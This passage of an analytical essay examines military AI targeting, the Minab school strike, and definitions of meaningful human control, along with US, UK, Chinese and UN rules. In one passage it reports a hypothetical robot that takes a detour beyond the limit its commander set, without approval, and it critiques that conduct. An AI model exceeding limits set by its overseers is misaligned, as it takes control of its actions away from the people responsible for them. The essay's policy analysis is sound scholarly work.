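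By October the reported findings had changed. Investigators had concluded that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Almost immediately, the military had evidence that it had hit the site of a school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). The findings reached Central Command in April, and an official attributed the further delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers, according to KEYT. The Pentagon had still not released the report on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

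A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because US forces had failed to update their databases or confirm that the building was a military objective. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission called this more than negligence. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school itself was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The US government rejected the mission's report.

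There is therefore good evidence that the United States was responsible and that old data was used, although the Pentagon has not formally accepted the blame. A role for AI has been reported but not established. The public also doesn't know what "over-reliance" means here. Maven might have picked out the building as a target, or only passed on the agency's old label in a form that looked current. Or the software might have sped up the rest of the planning so much that officers skipped a check they used to make. Better image recognition might help in the first case, but the other two call for somebody to look at a recent picture.

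The same kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA relied on outdated maps and misidentified the building. Military planners assumed the agency had verified the site. Software like Maven could make such assumptions more common, because each officer can also assume the system has checked the target.

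### When people kept the controls

The public record contains few clear cases of a force withdrawing an automated weapon from combat because its crew couldn't supervise it. Armies have more often avoided the problem by keeping a person connected to the weapon.

The best example is the fibre-optic drone, which trails a thin cable back to its pilot. Radio jamming has no effect on the cable, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. Kostiuk and colleagues date its emergence to 2024 and argue that it made much electronic warfare against drones obsolete. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of a Ukrainian committee on AI, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian industry had concentrated on AI for the final approach while Russia attached cables and scaled up production. In his view the cables worked far better. They also preserved human judgment, although neither army chose them for that purpose,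 which shows that an army can lose its radio link without having to hand the attack to software.

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times said it chose to leave the final decision to strike with an operator. Matviyuk said this was to protect civilians, though he also wants pilots to do less and less of the work. The companies have an interest in sounding responsible, but they also have a practical reason to keep an operator, because the software misses camouflaged targets.

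Ground robots have stayed under close control for similar reasons. Ukraine's robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that year that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. In a comparable operation in December 2024, people steered the ground robots remotely. Kostiuk and colleagues think small teams of people and machines are still more practical than autonomous swarms because communications and software are not reliable enough.

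### Necessity, or bounds set beforehand?

One reading of this record is that necessity overrides design limits. A drone crew that can hit 22 targets instead of four will not wait for a perfect way to call off attacks, and an enemy that automates first puts pressure on others to do the same. A military can also get around a supplier's limits by switching suppliers. According to Gungor, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully automated strikes or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon ended the partnership and relied on xAI.

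The other reading is that people remain in charge because they set the bounds. A naval officer who forbids automatic fire in the helicopters' lane has made a real decision about the helicopters, perhaps a better one than anybody could make in five seconds. This works only if the bounds describe the right targets and stay accurate until the weapon hits.

| Case | Last human decision about the target | Usual time before the hit | What can make it wrong |
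|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Rules for a kind of object | Minutes or hours | A decoy or friendly aircraft fits the rules |
| Drone guided to a marked target | One vehicle or position | Seconds | A civilian comes close |
| Drone that finds its own target | An area and a kind of target | Minutes or longer | A civilian lorry resembles a military one |
| Strike from a recommended list | One building or person | Minutes to days | The information was already false |

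The second reading fits the ship's gun well and the marked target fairly well. It fits a drone hunting for lorries only if civilians stay off the road, and the people who launched the drone may be unable to tell whether civilians are there.

Both readings have problems when applied to target lists. Necessity is a weak excuse for hitting a building that had stood in the same place for years, although commanders can fairly reply that surprise matters on the first day and that missile launchers will move if a strike is delayed. But a target database and a no-strike list are also bounds that people set beforehand, and at Minab they were about ten years out of date, so an officer who checked them before approving the strike would have followed the procedure and still hit a school.

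Software could easily enforce a better limit. It could hold back any building whose last confirmed image was, say, more than a year old until an analyst had looked at a new one. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools, so they don't get them.

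## What is meaningful human control, and can it be made precise?

Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon's use to be responsible for it. Commanders and designers can make it fairly precise for one weapon in one setting, but nobody has found a single definition that fits every weapon. The main disagreement is over whether people must control each attack or only the limits within which a weapon attacks by itself.

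Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds deciding on each target in Gaza. A naval crew that switches a gun to automatic may have more control than those officers did, even though the crew doesn't decide on each target.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. A month earlier, the British government had promised Parliament that people would always control the operation of weapons. But its defence ministry had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its sensors, without human approval. The ministry thought this could be entirely legal.

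If both statements were true, "human control" could mean very little. Someone always sets a few limits on a weapon's mission, and Article 36 thought that this alone was clearly not enough. It added the word "meaningful" and listed three requirements:

- Information: operators and planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting each object as a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
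- Action: an operator starts the attack with a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The group applied these requirements to "individual attacks". One attack could include several objects, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon went on to further attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target, its surroundings and the likely harm.

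That November, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) used the same example as DiNapoli, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, to show what the word should exclude. Article 36 (2015) made the same point to British members of parliament.

By May 2014 "meaningful human control" was a major theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to medicine and driverless cars. But even its supporters haven't settled what makes control "meaningful", as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. UN negotiators now write "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, suspects that some states found the older phrase too political.

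### Attempts at a definition

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, proposed a very strict definition in 2014. It required a commander to be fully aware of the target area and able to react to any change since the attack was planned. The commander also needed time to think about the target and the likely harm, and a quick way to call off the attack.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that hardly any weapon has ever met this standard. People have attacked places they couldn't fully see since the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown stone. They looked instead at weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, and concluded that control over them has three components:

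1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. The weapon's design and testing, and its operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

By this definition, a pilot who fires at a distant aircraft using only radar data is in control, because the pilot judges the shot using knowledge of the missile and the wider situation as well. Several people can also share the necessary knowledge. If planners and lawyers have approved a bridge as a target, they are responsible for that choice, and the pilot who bombs it is responsible for the bombing.

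The definition is practical, but it doesn't specify how much knowledge is "enough". CNAS (2015), the think tank that published the paper, told the UN talks that these ideas helped explain existing practice but did not settle whether states should adopt the standard.

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply a theory. They started from an existing account of when people are responsible for their actions, known as "guidance control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, summarise its two parts: whatever process produces the action must respond to reasons for and against it, and the process must be the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these into two conditions for machines:

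- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- Tracing: what the system does traces back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

The reasons can include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. Suppose a drone is diving at a tank when the crew climb out with their hands up. Their surrender is a reason to stop, so if the drone continues and nobody can divert it, the system fails the tracking condition. If nobody involved in the launch knew the drone couldn't recognise a surrender, the system probably fails the tracing condition too.

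Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything that matters morally around them. Wood replies with the example of an office thermostat. It can't detect that a visitor with a medical condition needs a warmer room, but the owner who set it still controls it. Even if the owner can adjust it only in the early morning, forgetting about the visitor is carelessness rather than a lack of control.

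That seems right for a visit the owner knew about. It is less convincing if the visitor turns up unannounced at noon, because nobody could have accounted for the visitor while the setting could still be changed. Much of the trouble with unsupervised weapons comes from unexpected changes like this.

A more practical 2020 report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross grouped ways of keeping control into limits on the weapon, such as its targets and how long it operates; limits on its setting, such as keeping civilians out; and arrangements for people to supervise it and intervene. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* similarly proposes a test based on time, geography and discernment. An engineer can measure some of these things, such as time in minutes and area in square kilometres, but someone still has to decide what the limits should be.

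### The argument from responsibility

Most of these accounts rely on some version of the following argument:

1. The law of armed conflict requires judgments about particular attacks.
2. Only people can answer for those judgments.
3. People therefore need enough knowledge, time and power over each attack to make them.

The claim about law is strongest for proportionality, the rule that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 36 argues that nobody can specify the point at which harm becomes excessive, so each case requires a moral judgment. The law also develops as people interpret it, argue over it and choose to obey it, which machines can't do for them.

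One objection is that results matter more than who makes the judgment. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula argues that well-designed autonomous weapons with experienced operators could make the use of force more ethical. If such weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a rule that kept soldiers in charge would lead to more civilian deaths. The essay *Crimes of Dispassion* answers that there are moral limits on making violence systematic, and that colonial wars and genocides have involved systematic violence.

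That comparison doesn't show that a weapon that spares civilians is wrong. A better reply is that accuracy and proportionality are different problems. A machine may become better than any soldier at telling a tank from a tractor, but that wouldn't settle how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on a bridge.

Wood objects to the phrase "individual attacks" because, in law, an "attack" can be a larger concerted effort, so one judgment may cover many shots. Article 36 had already allowed an attack to include several objects, so they disagree about how much one judgment can cover. A commander can reasonably judge an attack on a column of ten tanks as a whole, but would find it much harder to judge, in one decision at dawn, every lorry that will use a road that day.

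The claim that only people can answer for attacks is less controversial than the fear that AI will leave nobody accountable. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI doesn't create an accountability gap by itself, and that any gap comes from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has objected that human warfare already involves mistakes that nobody answers for. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that this is no reason to accept such gaps as inevitable. It also questions whether human and autonomous warfare can be cleanly compared, because autonomous weapons operate within larger systems of people and machines.

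A recent case supports the view that responsibility doesn't vanish. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, according to a New York Times investigation cited in Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*. Its operators had programmed it to fly towards a petrol station, and software then chose the exact object to attack, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed and exploded nearby. The people who sent it there are obvious candidates for blame. Blame would be harder to assign if they had sent it to an army depot and the software had chosen a passing bus.

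Even if only people can be responsible for attacks, they may not need to control each one. Wood compares an autonomous weapon to a grenade that a soldier throws into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier can't call the grenade back and may not know about civilians inside, but is still responsible for throwing it.

A grenade, however, goes off within seconds in one place, so what the soldier knew is unlikely to go out of date. That is more likely to happen with a weapon that searches for hours. This suggests a narrower conclusion, that someone needs enough knowledge, time and power to control the last decision that determines whom a weapon may hit, and that what they know must stay true until the weapon stops.

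### Control through bounds set beforehand

In *Ethics and Information Technology*, Wood defends some weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that control depends on the policy loop.

The main example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users can make up for this in several ways:

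- Choose hardware that limits the damage. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away.
- Keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night when tanks are out and farmers aren't.
- Make it switch itself off after an hour.
- Require several sensors to agree before it attacks, and add a camera or a list of markings it must never attack.
- Adapt the sensors to the place. On soft ground, where tanks produce little vibration, the users might turn off the seismic sensor.

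Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on US policy, also puts the human role in shaping the mission beforehand, through certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

Wood calls such weapons "will-extending", because they carry out a choice a person has already made. Decision support software can be "will-offloading" if people defer to its recommendations and stop making their own choices. Wood assumes that users act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, since their users couldn't know what they were launching.

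The account defines control broadly. According to Wood, a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it criminally. A soldier who knows about the bulldozer problem and launches the anti-tank weapon beside a busy building site would also be in control, but a soldier who had never learned about the problem might not be. That result is odd if the standard is meant to protect civilians. The standard makes more sense as a way to identify who is to blame, while other rules of war forbid the launch itself.

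### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace control with command. They take meaningful human control to mean that an operator directly oversees a machine and can intervene. They think this defeats the purpose of autonomy, since forces want machines that can act when nobody can supervise them. An enemy can also jam a constant radio link.

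Their alternative copies "mission command", in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits, and let them choose the method. The machine would receive its orders the same way. Responsibility would rest with the unit and its existing chain of command, and would not depend on whether one operator could have pressed a stop button.

They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey, the robot must report back with a recommendation. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7%. The robot tries to ask for guidance, but the radio link has failed, and it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves it partway through.

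The robot exceeded a limit because its software gave the commander's purpose priority. Most commanders would welcome such a robot, but a weapon with the same freedom might leave its search area to pursue a tank column that the commander wanted destroyed. Wood's kind of control depends on limits that the weapon can't relax. Hepworth and colleagues also want certified bounds on a machine's behaviour, but a medical evacuation doesn't show whether commanders would keep those bounds firm in an attack.

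Responsibility is also a problem, because an army can't punish a robot that goes beyond its orders. If responsibility rests with "the unit", each member may be able to blame another. Command would work better as a standard if the orders also named the person responsible for each limit.

### When practice lowers the standard

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts were more pessimistic in their 2021 report *Meaning-less Human Control*. They studied air defence systems and argued that decades of practice had already made the standard meaningless. Crews kept a formal role, but machines took over more and more of the work. People often lacked the time or understanding to question a target, and armed forces came to treat this arrangement as normal.

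This is a serious challenge to Horowitz and Scharre, who base their definition on accepted practice. They count automatic air and missile defences among their examples of meaningful control. If that practice is poor, whatever armies have got used to could meet their definition. In their own footnotes, they cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real example of an accountability gap.

The definition can still hold if people apply it to what crews actually do. The Patriot crews, with their poor displays and training, would fail at least two of the three components. Well-known accidents show that an army can't prove it has control by citing a weapon's forty years in service. They are a poor sample of ordinary use, though, so they don't show that every air defence crew lacks control.

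### Judgment in close combat

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

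*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues against letting machines decide whom to attack. A figure in a window might be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot, and a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out intentions from context, while software compares sensor data with patterns it has learned. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is much less they could misidentify.

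The story is poor evidence that people judge well, since an experienced leader with several sources of information got it wrong. Ramos says AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The claim that software can never replace human judgment in close combat is also a prediction about technology and could turn out to be false. The call to the commander is stronger evidence for keeping a person in charge, because someone knew what he had decided and why, and could answer for it at once, as the tracing condition requires.

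### Five weapons

The five cases below show where the definitions differ. The column on stopping an attack reflects the strict 2014 definition, and the column on informed decisions reflects Horowitz and Scharre's. The last column combines the SIPRI–Red Cross limits with the requirement that knowledge stay true until the weapon stops.

| Case | Can someone stop each attack? | Does someone make an informed decision? | Do the bounds hold until the end? |
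|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | No | Yes, if the people laying it know who uses the road | Only while civilians stay away |
| Homing missile | Usually not after launch | Yes, with good evidence about the target | Usually, because the flight is short |
| Automatic close-in gun | Sometimes, but perhaps too late for the first burst | Yes, when the crew sets the rules and switches it on | Usually at sea, less reliably over land |
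| Loitering munition with a set area and time | Not if it has no radio link | Yes, if someone has checked the area | Depends on the traffic and the length of the search |
| Person approving listed targets in seconds | Yes, formally | No | Only if the list is correct |

A simple anti-vehicle mine explodes under anything heavy enough, including a loaded bus. It responds only to weight, so it fails the tracking condition unless people keep buses off the road. Wood regards laying anti-tank mines as acceptable with proper precautions, which might mean fencing the area, recording each position and fitting a timer. Without a timer, the engineers who laid the mine might have control in the first week but none ten years later, when families are driving on the road again.

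Michael Horowitz, interviewed by Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, gives the example of a missile that homes in on enemy radar. The pilot can't control it after launch, and the radar could be on top of a school. The strict definition would rule this missile out. But at 800 metres a second it covers 40 kilometres in 50 seconds, so the pilot's information has little time to go out of date. If the pilot never knew about the school, a stop button would help only if someone found out within those 50 seconds, so better intelligence before the launch would help more.

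Wood argues that the demand for control over individual attacks would ban automatic anti-missile defences such as the Phalanx gun and is therefore a "ban in disguise". Article 36's original position was less clear. It noted that defenders of these guns said operators understood the sensors and controlled where and for how long the guns operated, but it complained that British doctrine didn't specify how tight those limits should be. A crew at sea can meet the demand for limits by tightening the gun's firing rules, though the rounds that hit the USS Missouri show that the rules must also cover what lies behind the target.

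Suppose an unsupervised loitering munition searches four square kilometres for tanks and can't tell a tank from a tractor. If tractors cross the area at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one appears is about 5% during a 30-minute search and about 70% during a 12-hour search. The weapon, its software and the area are the same in both cases, so "limited in area and time" means little without an estimate of how often tractors cross. Even an accurate average would be a poor guide if fighting made many farmers flee on their tractors at once.

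Hepworth and colleagues thought it would be hard to point to a successfully deployed fully autonomous weapon. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten drones struck targets that AI had identified, killing at least two combatants. The drones' maker said of the selected area that "we know everything will be dead". Killing everything in an area could be acceptable in a field that holds only enemy soldiers, but it would be indefensible in a village. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that laws written for human decisions don't cover such weapons. The law can still apply to the choice of area, although it offers less guidance on what happens inside it.

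Roth's *AI weapons systems are already here* quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If that is accurate, the officer met Article 36's requirement for a positive action but not its requirement for information. The tracing condition is also unmet if nobody in the process understood why a particular man was on the target list.

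Wood would call this will-offloading, and considers it a greater moral and legal hazard than a well-bounded autonomous weapon. But the contrast depends on how people act, so it doesn't always match the type of machine. A staff could investigate each name properly, and a careless operator could accept the search area that software suggests for the munition without looking at a map.

The list has the weakest claim to human control of the five cases, even though it is the only one in which a person approves every target. So a precise rule can't just count approvals. For each weapon and mission, it could require commanders to record who makes the last decision about possible targets, what that person must know, how long the information will remain valid and what happens when it expires. The answers can include exact numbers, but the numbers for a ship's gun would make no sense for a mine.

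### Why usable design is necessary but not sufficient

Every account of control requires someone to understand the weapon, so each depends partly on design. An officer can't set a sensible search area if the screen doesn't show where the munition will go when the wind changes. Liu and Xu connect meaningful human control to human-centred AI, arguing that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how a system reaches its decisions. Horowitz and Scharre include design, testing and training in their definition for a similar reason.

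But good design can't guarantee that commanders use it to increase control. The officers in the invented headquarters cell had nine minutes for each of 80 targets in a shift. If better software let them review a target just as carefully in four and a half minutes, they could use the spare time to look for fresh evidence. If their commander doubled the list to 160 targets, though, they would have no spare time, and with 240 they would have only three minutes per target, too little for a careful review even with the better software.

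That danger is realistic. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised it at a Washington hearing in September 2026. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, fears that judgment will become "procedural rather than reflective" as targeting speeds up.

Design also can't correct false information. Even an excellent display would have shown the old military label on the Minab school. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for certification that would open a system's design choices to review before the government awards a contract. Such a review could check that a weapon switches itself off on time and that its screen shows the age of each image, but it couldn't ensure that anyone replaces old images with new ones.

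Operators also need the authority to refuse and the willingness to use it. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people who want a "human in the loop" are imagining someone like Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided not to alert his superiors when a computer system indicated an American missile launch, because he believed the warning was false. He was right, but he took a serious risk. If officers expect punishment for every target they reject, they will rarely use a reject button, however well it is designed.

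## What human role do military policies and international rules require?

American policy requires weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a text that countries agreed on at the UN in September 2026 requires human judgment and control. Neither requires a person to approve each attack. Armed forces mostly decide for themselves how much judgment is enough, although American policy requires US forces to check that trained operators can understand the weapon.

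### The American judgment standard

The main U.S. rule is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on where a force uses the weapon. A crew might exercise enough judgment on the open sea by setting the rules for automatic fire, but might need to approve each shot in a busy harbour.

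The directive defines a class of weapons that attack without further intervention by an operator and sets out how to get one approved. It does not promise to keep a human in the loop, although people often think it does. Before development starts, senior officials must verify that people will be able to exercise judgment in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon. A commander who chooses the area, time limit and type of target exercises judgment in planning, even if nobody watches the attack.

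Other duties limit this freedom. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input before continuing. A munition with orders to search four square kilometres for 30 minutes must therefore stop at the boundary and when its time runs out. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a 12-hour search could also comply if the commander intended it, although far more tractors might cross the area in that time.

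The directive also allows for some mistakes. It calls for programmes to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this reduction does not mean never engaging targets.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both stages. The research chief must also approve development, and the acquisition chief must also approve fielding. The table shows how the rules apply to five systems.

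| System | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Airfield missile defence in automatic mode, with a crew supervising | No | It defends a base with people on it against incoming missiles |
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot marked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Munition that searches an area for tanks by itself | Yes, twice | It selects its own targets |
| Headquarters software that recommends targets | Directive doesn't apply | It is not a weapon system |
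| Anti-vehicle mine | Directive doesn't apply | It excludes mines |

The exemption for supervised defences covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. A gun that shoots down rockets does not need the senior review, but it would if the Army meant it to fire automatically at people climbing the airfield's fence. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover a weapon that its users intend to work autonomously in any mode.

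Headquarters software is the largest gap. The directive does not limit the shift towards AI-initiated actions in the April 2026 targeting doctrine unless the software becomes part of a weapon system. One reason to regulate such software separately from weapons is that a wrong recommendation harms nobody if an officer catches it, but officers with a long list of targets may catch few of the errors.

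A weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or expected surroundings change so much that they fall outside what the officials approved. If they approved the tank-hunting munition for empty desert, using it over farmland should require another review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers the review and its checklist but doesn't mention the basic rules on judgment, testing and interfaces. A hurried programme should still follow those rules, but fewer outsiders would check that it did.

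### Understandable controls as a condition of fielding

The directive's rules on interfaces come closest to making human-centred design compulsory. An interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also make clear what the system is doing and how to switch functions on and off.

For weapons that need senior review, the officials must verify all of this before fielding, along with whether the equipment, training and tactics have "been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. For example, the operator of the tank-hunting munition would have to understand from the screen that it will attack without further approval once it crosses a certain line on the map.

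Programmes must also test their weapons realistically, against opponents who adapt. They must look for unexpected behaviour and show that engineers can reprogram the software quickly if it goes wrong. After later software changes, they must test again to check that safety features still work.

These conditions are serious, but they set no pass mark for "readily understandable". Testers could require 95 out of 100 trained soldiers to predict correctly what the munition will do next, or they could accept a few soldiers saying that the screen seemed clear. The Army's IVAS headset programme had the same weakness when it measured soldiers' acceptance without deciding how much was enough. The word "trained" also allows a force to compensate for an awkward screen with more training, as the Army did with its DCGS-A intelligence software.

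It therefore matters who runs the tests. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a command for robotic and autonomous systems that could run its own tests. Because the command would exist to field these weapons, it would have a reason to pass them. Under the directive, the Pentagon's independent testing office must still approve the operational test plans for major programmes.

### The missing revision

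In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that directed the government to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" in intelligence and warfare. According to Just Security, it also ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, which meant by 28 September at the latest. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, reported on 27 September that the Pentagon had not yet released a new version.

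The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress. Section 251 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024 only requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change. Just Security recommends that the revision explain how narrowly an operator must specify a group of targets and where the directive places software that plans and carries out several steps. A revision meant to accelerate AI could instead shorten the senior review or widen the exemptions, and either change would allow more weapons to proceed with fewer people checking their interfaces.

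Just Security found no reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no direct denial from the Pentagon. The existing text would allow such a weapon after both reviews.

### Can a supplier set tighter limits?

Anthropic tried to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

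The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had reached nearly the opposite result, finding that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

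These rulings affect who decides how much human judgment a weapon needs, but they don't settle the amount, because they concern security in military purchasing and freedom of speech. The government can reasonably argue that elected leaders and their officers should set the rules of a war because they answer for it. But a supplier may know better than the buyer where its model fails, and a designation that punishes refusal gives other suppliers a reason to keep quiet about their own models' failures.

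### Britain and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence uses language close to the UN's. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". "Involvement" is a weaker word than "control", since a person who only chooses the search area is involved. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns its AI principles, including "human-centricity" and "understanding", into duties for the teams that build and use the software.

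China has said it opposes some autonomous weapons but describes them narrowly. In a working paper for the UN talks in 2022, it listed five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, it works without human intervention throughout, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a designer could avoid that label by adding a stop button.

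Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In its account, China called for AI to stay "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

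According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report in The Guardian, the American delegation mentioned the talks at that month's UN conference in Geneva but hesitated to accept a binding treaty. Both presidents could keep their word without changing any weapon, because an officer who approves a list of targets in seconds is involved in the decision, and so is a commander who launches a munition that operates for 12 hours.

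### What the law of armed conflict already requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm proportionate, and take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilian.

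With the tank-hunting munition, the commander who chooses the search area has this duty and must find out what else moves there. IHL has no rule on how long the munition may search or whether someone must approve each shot. The commander may launch the munition only after checking that the area is empty.

Article 36 of the same treaty, after which the British campaign group is named, requires each member state to determine, before using a new weapon, whether it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

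A legal review can stop a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific target, but it has much less effect on how people later use a lawful weapon. For example, a review of the cruise missile that hit the school in Minab would probably have found the missile lawful. States also review their own weapons and don't have to publish the results, so outsiders usually can't tell how strict a review was.

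### The UN text, clause by clause

From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tried to agree on elements for new rules. Its chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised a "rolling text". *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) included a call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", under which the human role depends on the circumstances.

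The group adopted a final version in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes what negotiators removed that night, and the table combines its account with those of the Red Cross, IANS and UN transcripts.

| Provision in the drafts | Does it affect design? | Result in September |
|---|---|---|
| Definition based on what a weapon can do | No, it sets the scope | Kept |
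| No use if people can't anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | Indirectly, because the weapon must be predictable enough | Restrictions on weapons that can't comply with IHL kept |
| No making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL | Yes | Removed |
| Human judgement and control | Indirectly, because people need the means to exercise it | Kept |
| Human review of targets that AI identifies | Yes, the weapon must wait | Removed |
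| Testing and other measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life | Yes | Risk measures kept, but references to design and development removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Yes | Removed |
| People can understand the weapon's use and likely effects | Yes | Kept |
| Legal reviews | Indirectly | Kept, under each state's own obligations |

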